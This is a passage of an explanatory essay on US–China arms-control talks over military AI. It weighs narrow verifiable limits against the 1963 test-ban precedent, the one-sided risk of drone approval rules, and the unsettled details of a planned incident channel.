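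A narrower agreement would limit only what the parties can check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions without on-site inspections. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Limits on AI could also shift activity to whatever is not covered. If two countries agreed to declare only their largest training runs, each could try to improve its finished models by giving them more computing time to answer questions, which the declarations would not cover. A narrow agreement is still worthwhile if the activity it stops is harmful in itself and nobody mistakes the agreement for a broader one.

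Without an agreement, each army is free to assume the worst and build accordingly. That may still be better than an agreement that puts whichever side keeps it at a disadvantage. A rule that drones must wait for an officer's approval would do this if only one side obeyed it. Neither government should redesign its weapons around the Shenzhen understanding until it has a way to detect a violation before a battle begins. Talks and an incident channel carry less of this risk because they don't require either side to disarm or wait.

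The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"), a report from Taiwan. Whether the round took place and what it produced remain unclear. Ten days before that date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Settling those details would be a small achievement but easy to check. Operators in Washington and Moscow used to test the 1963 hotline every hour, and either government could test the new channel by calling it.
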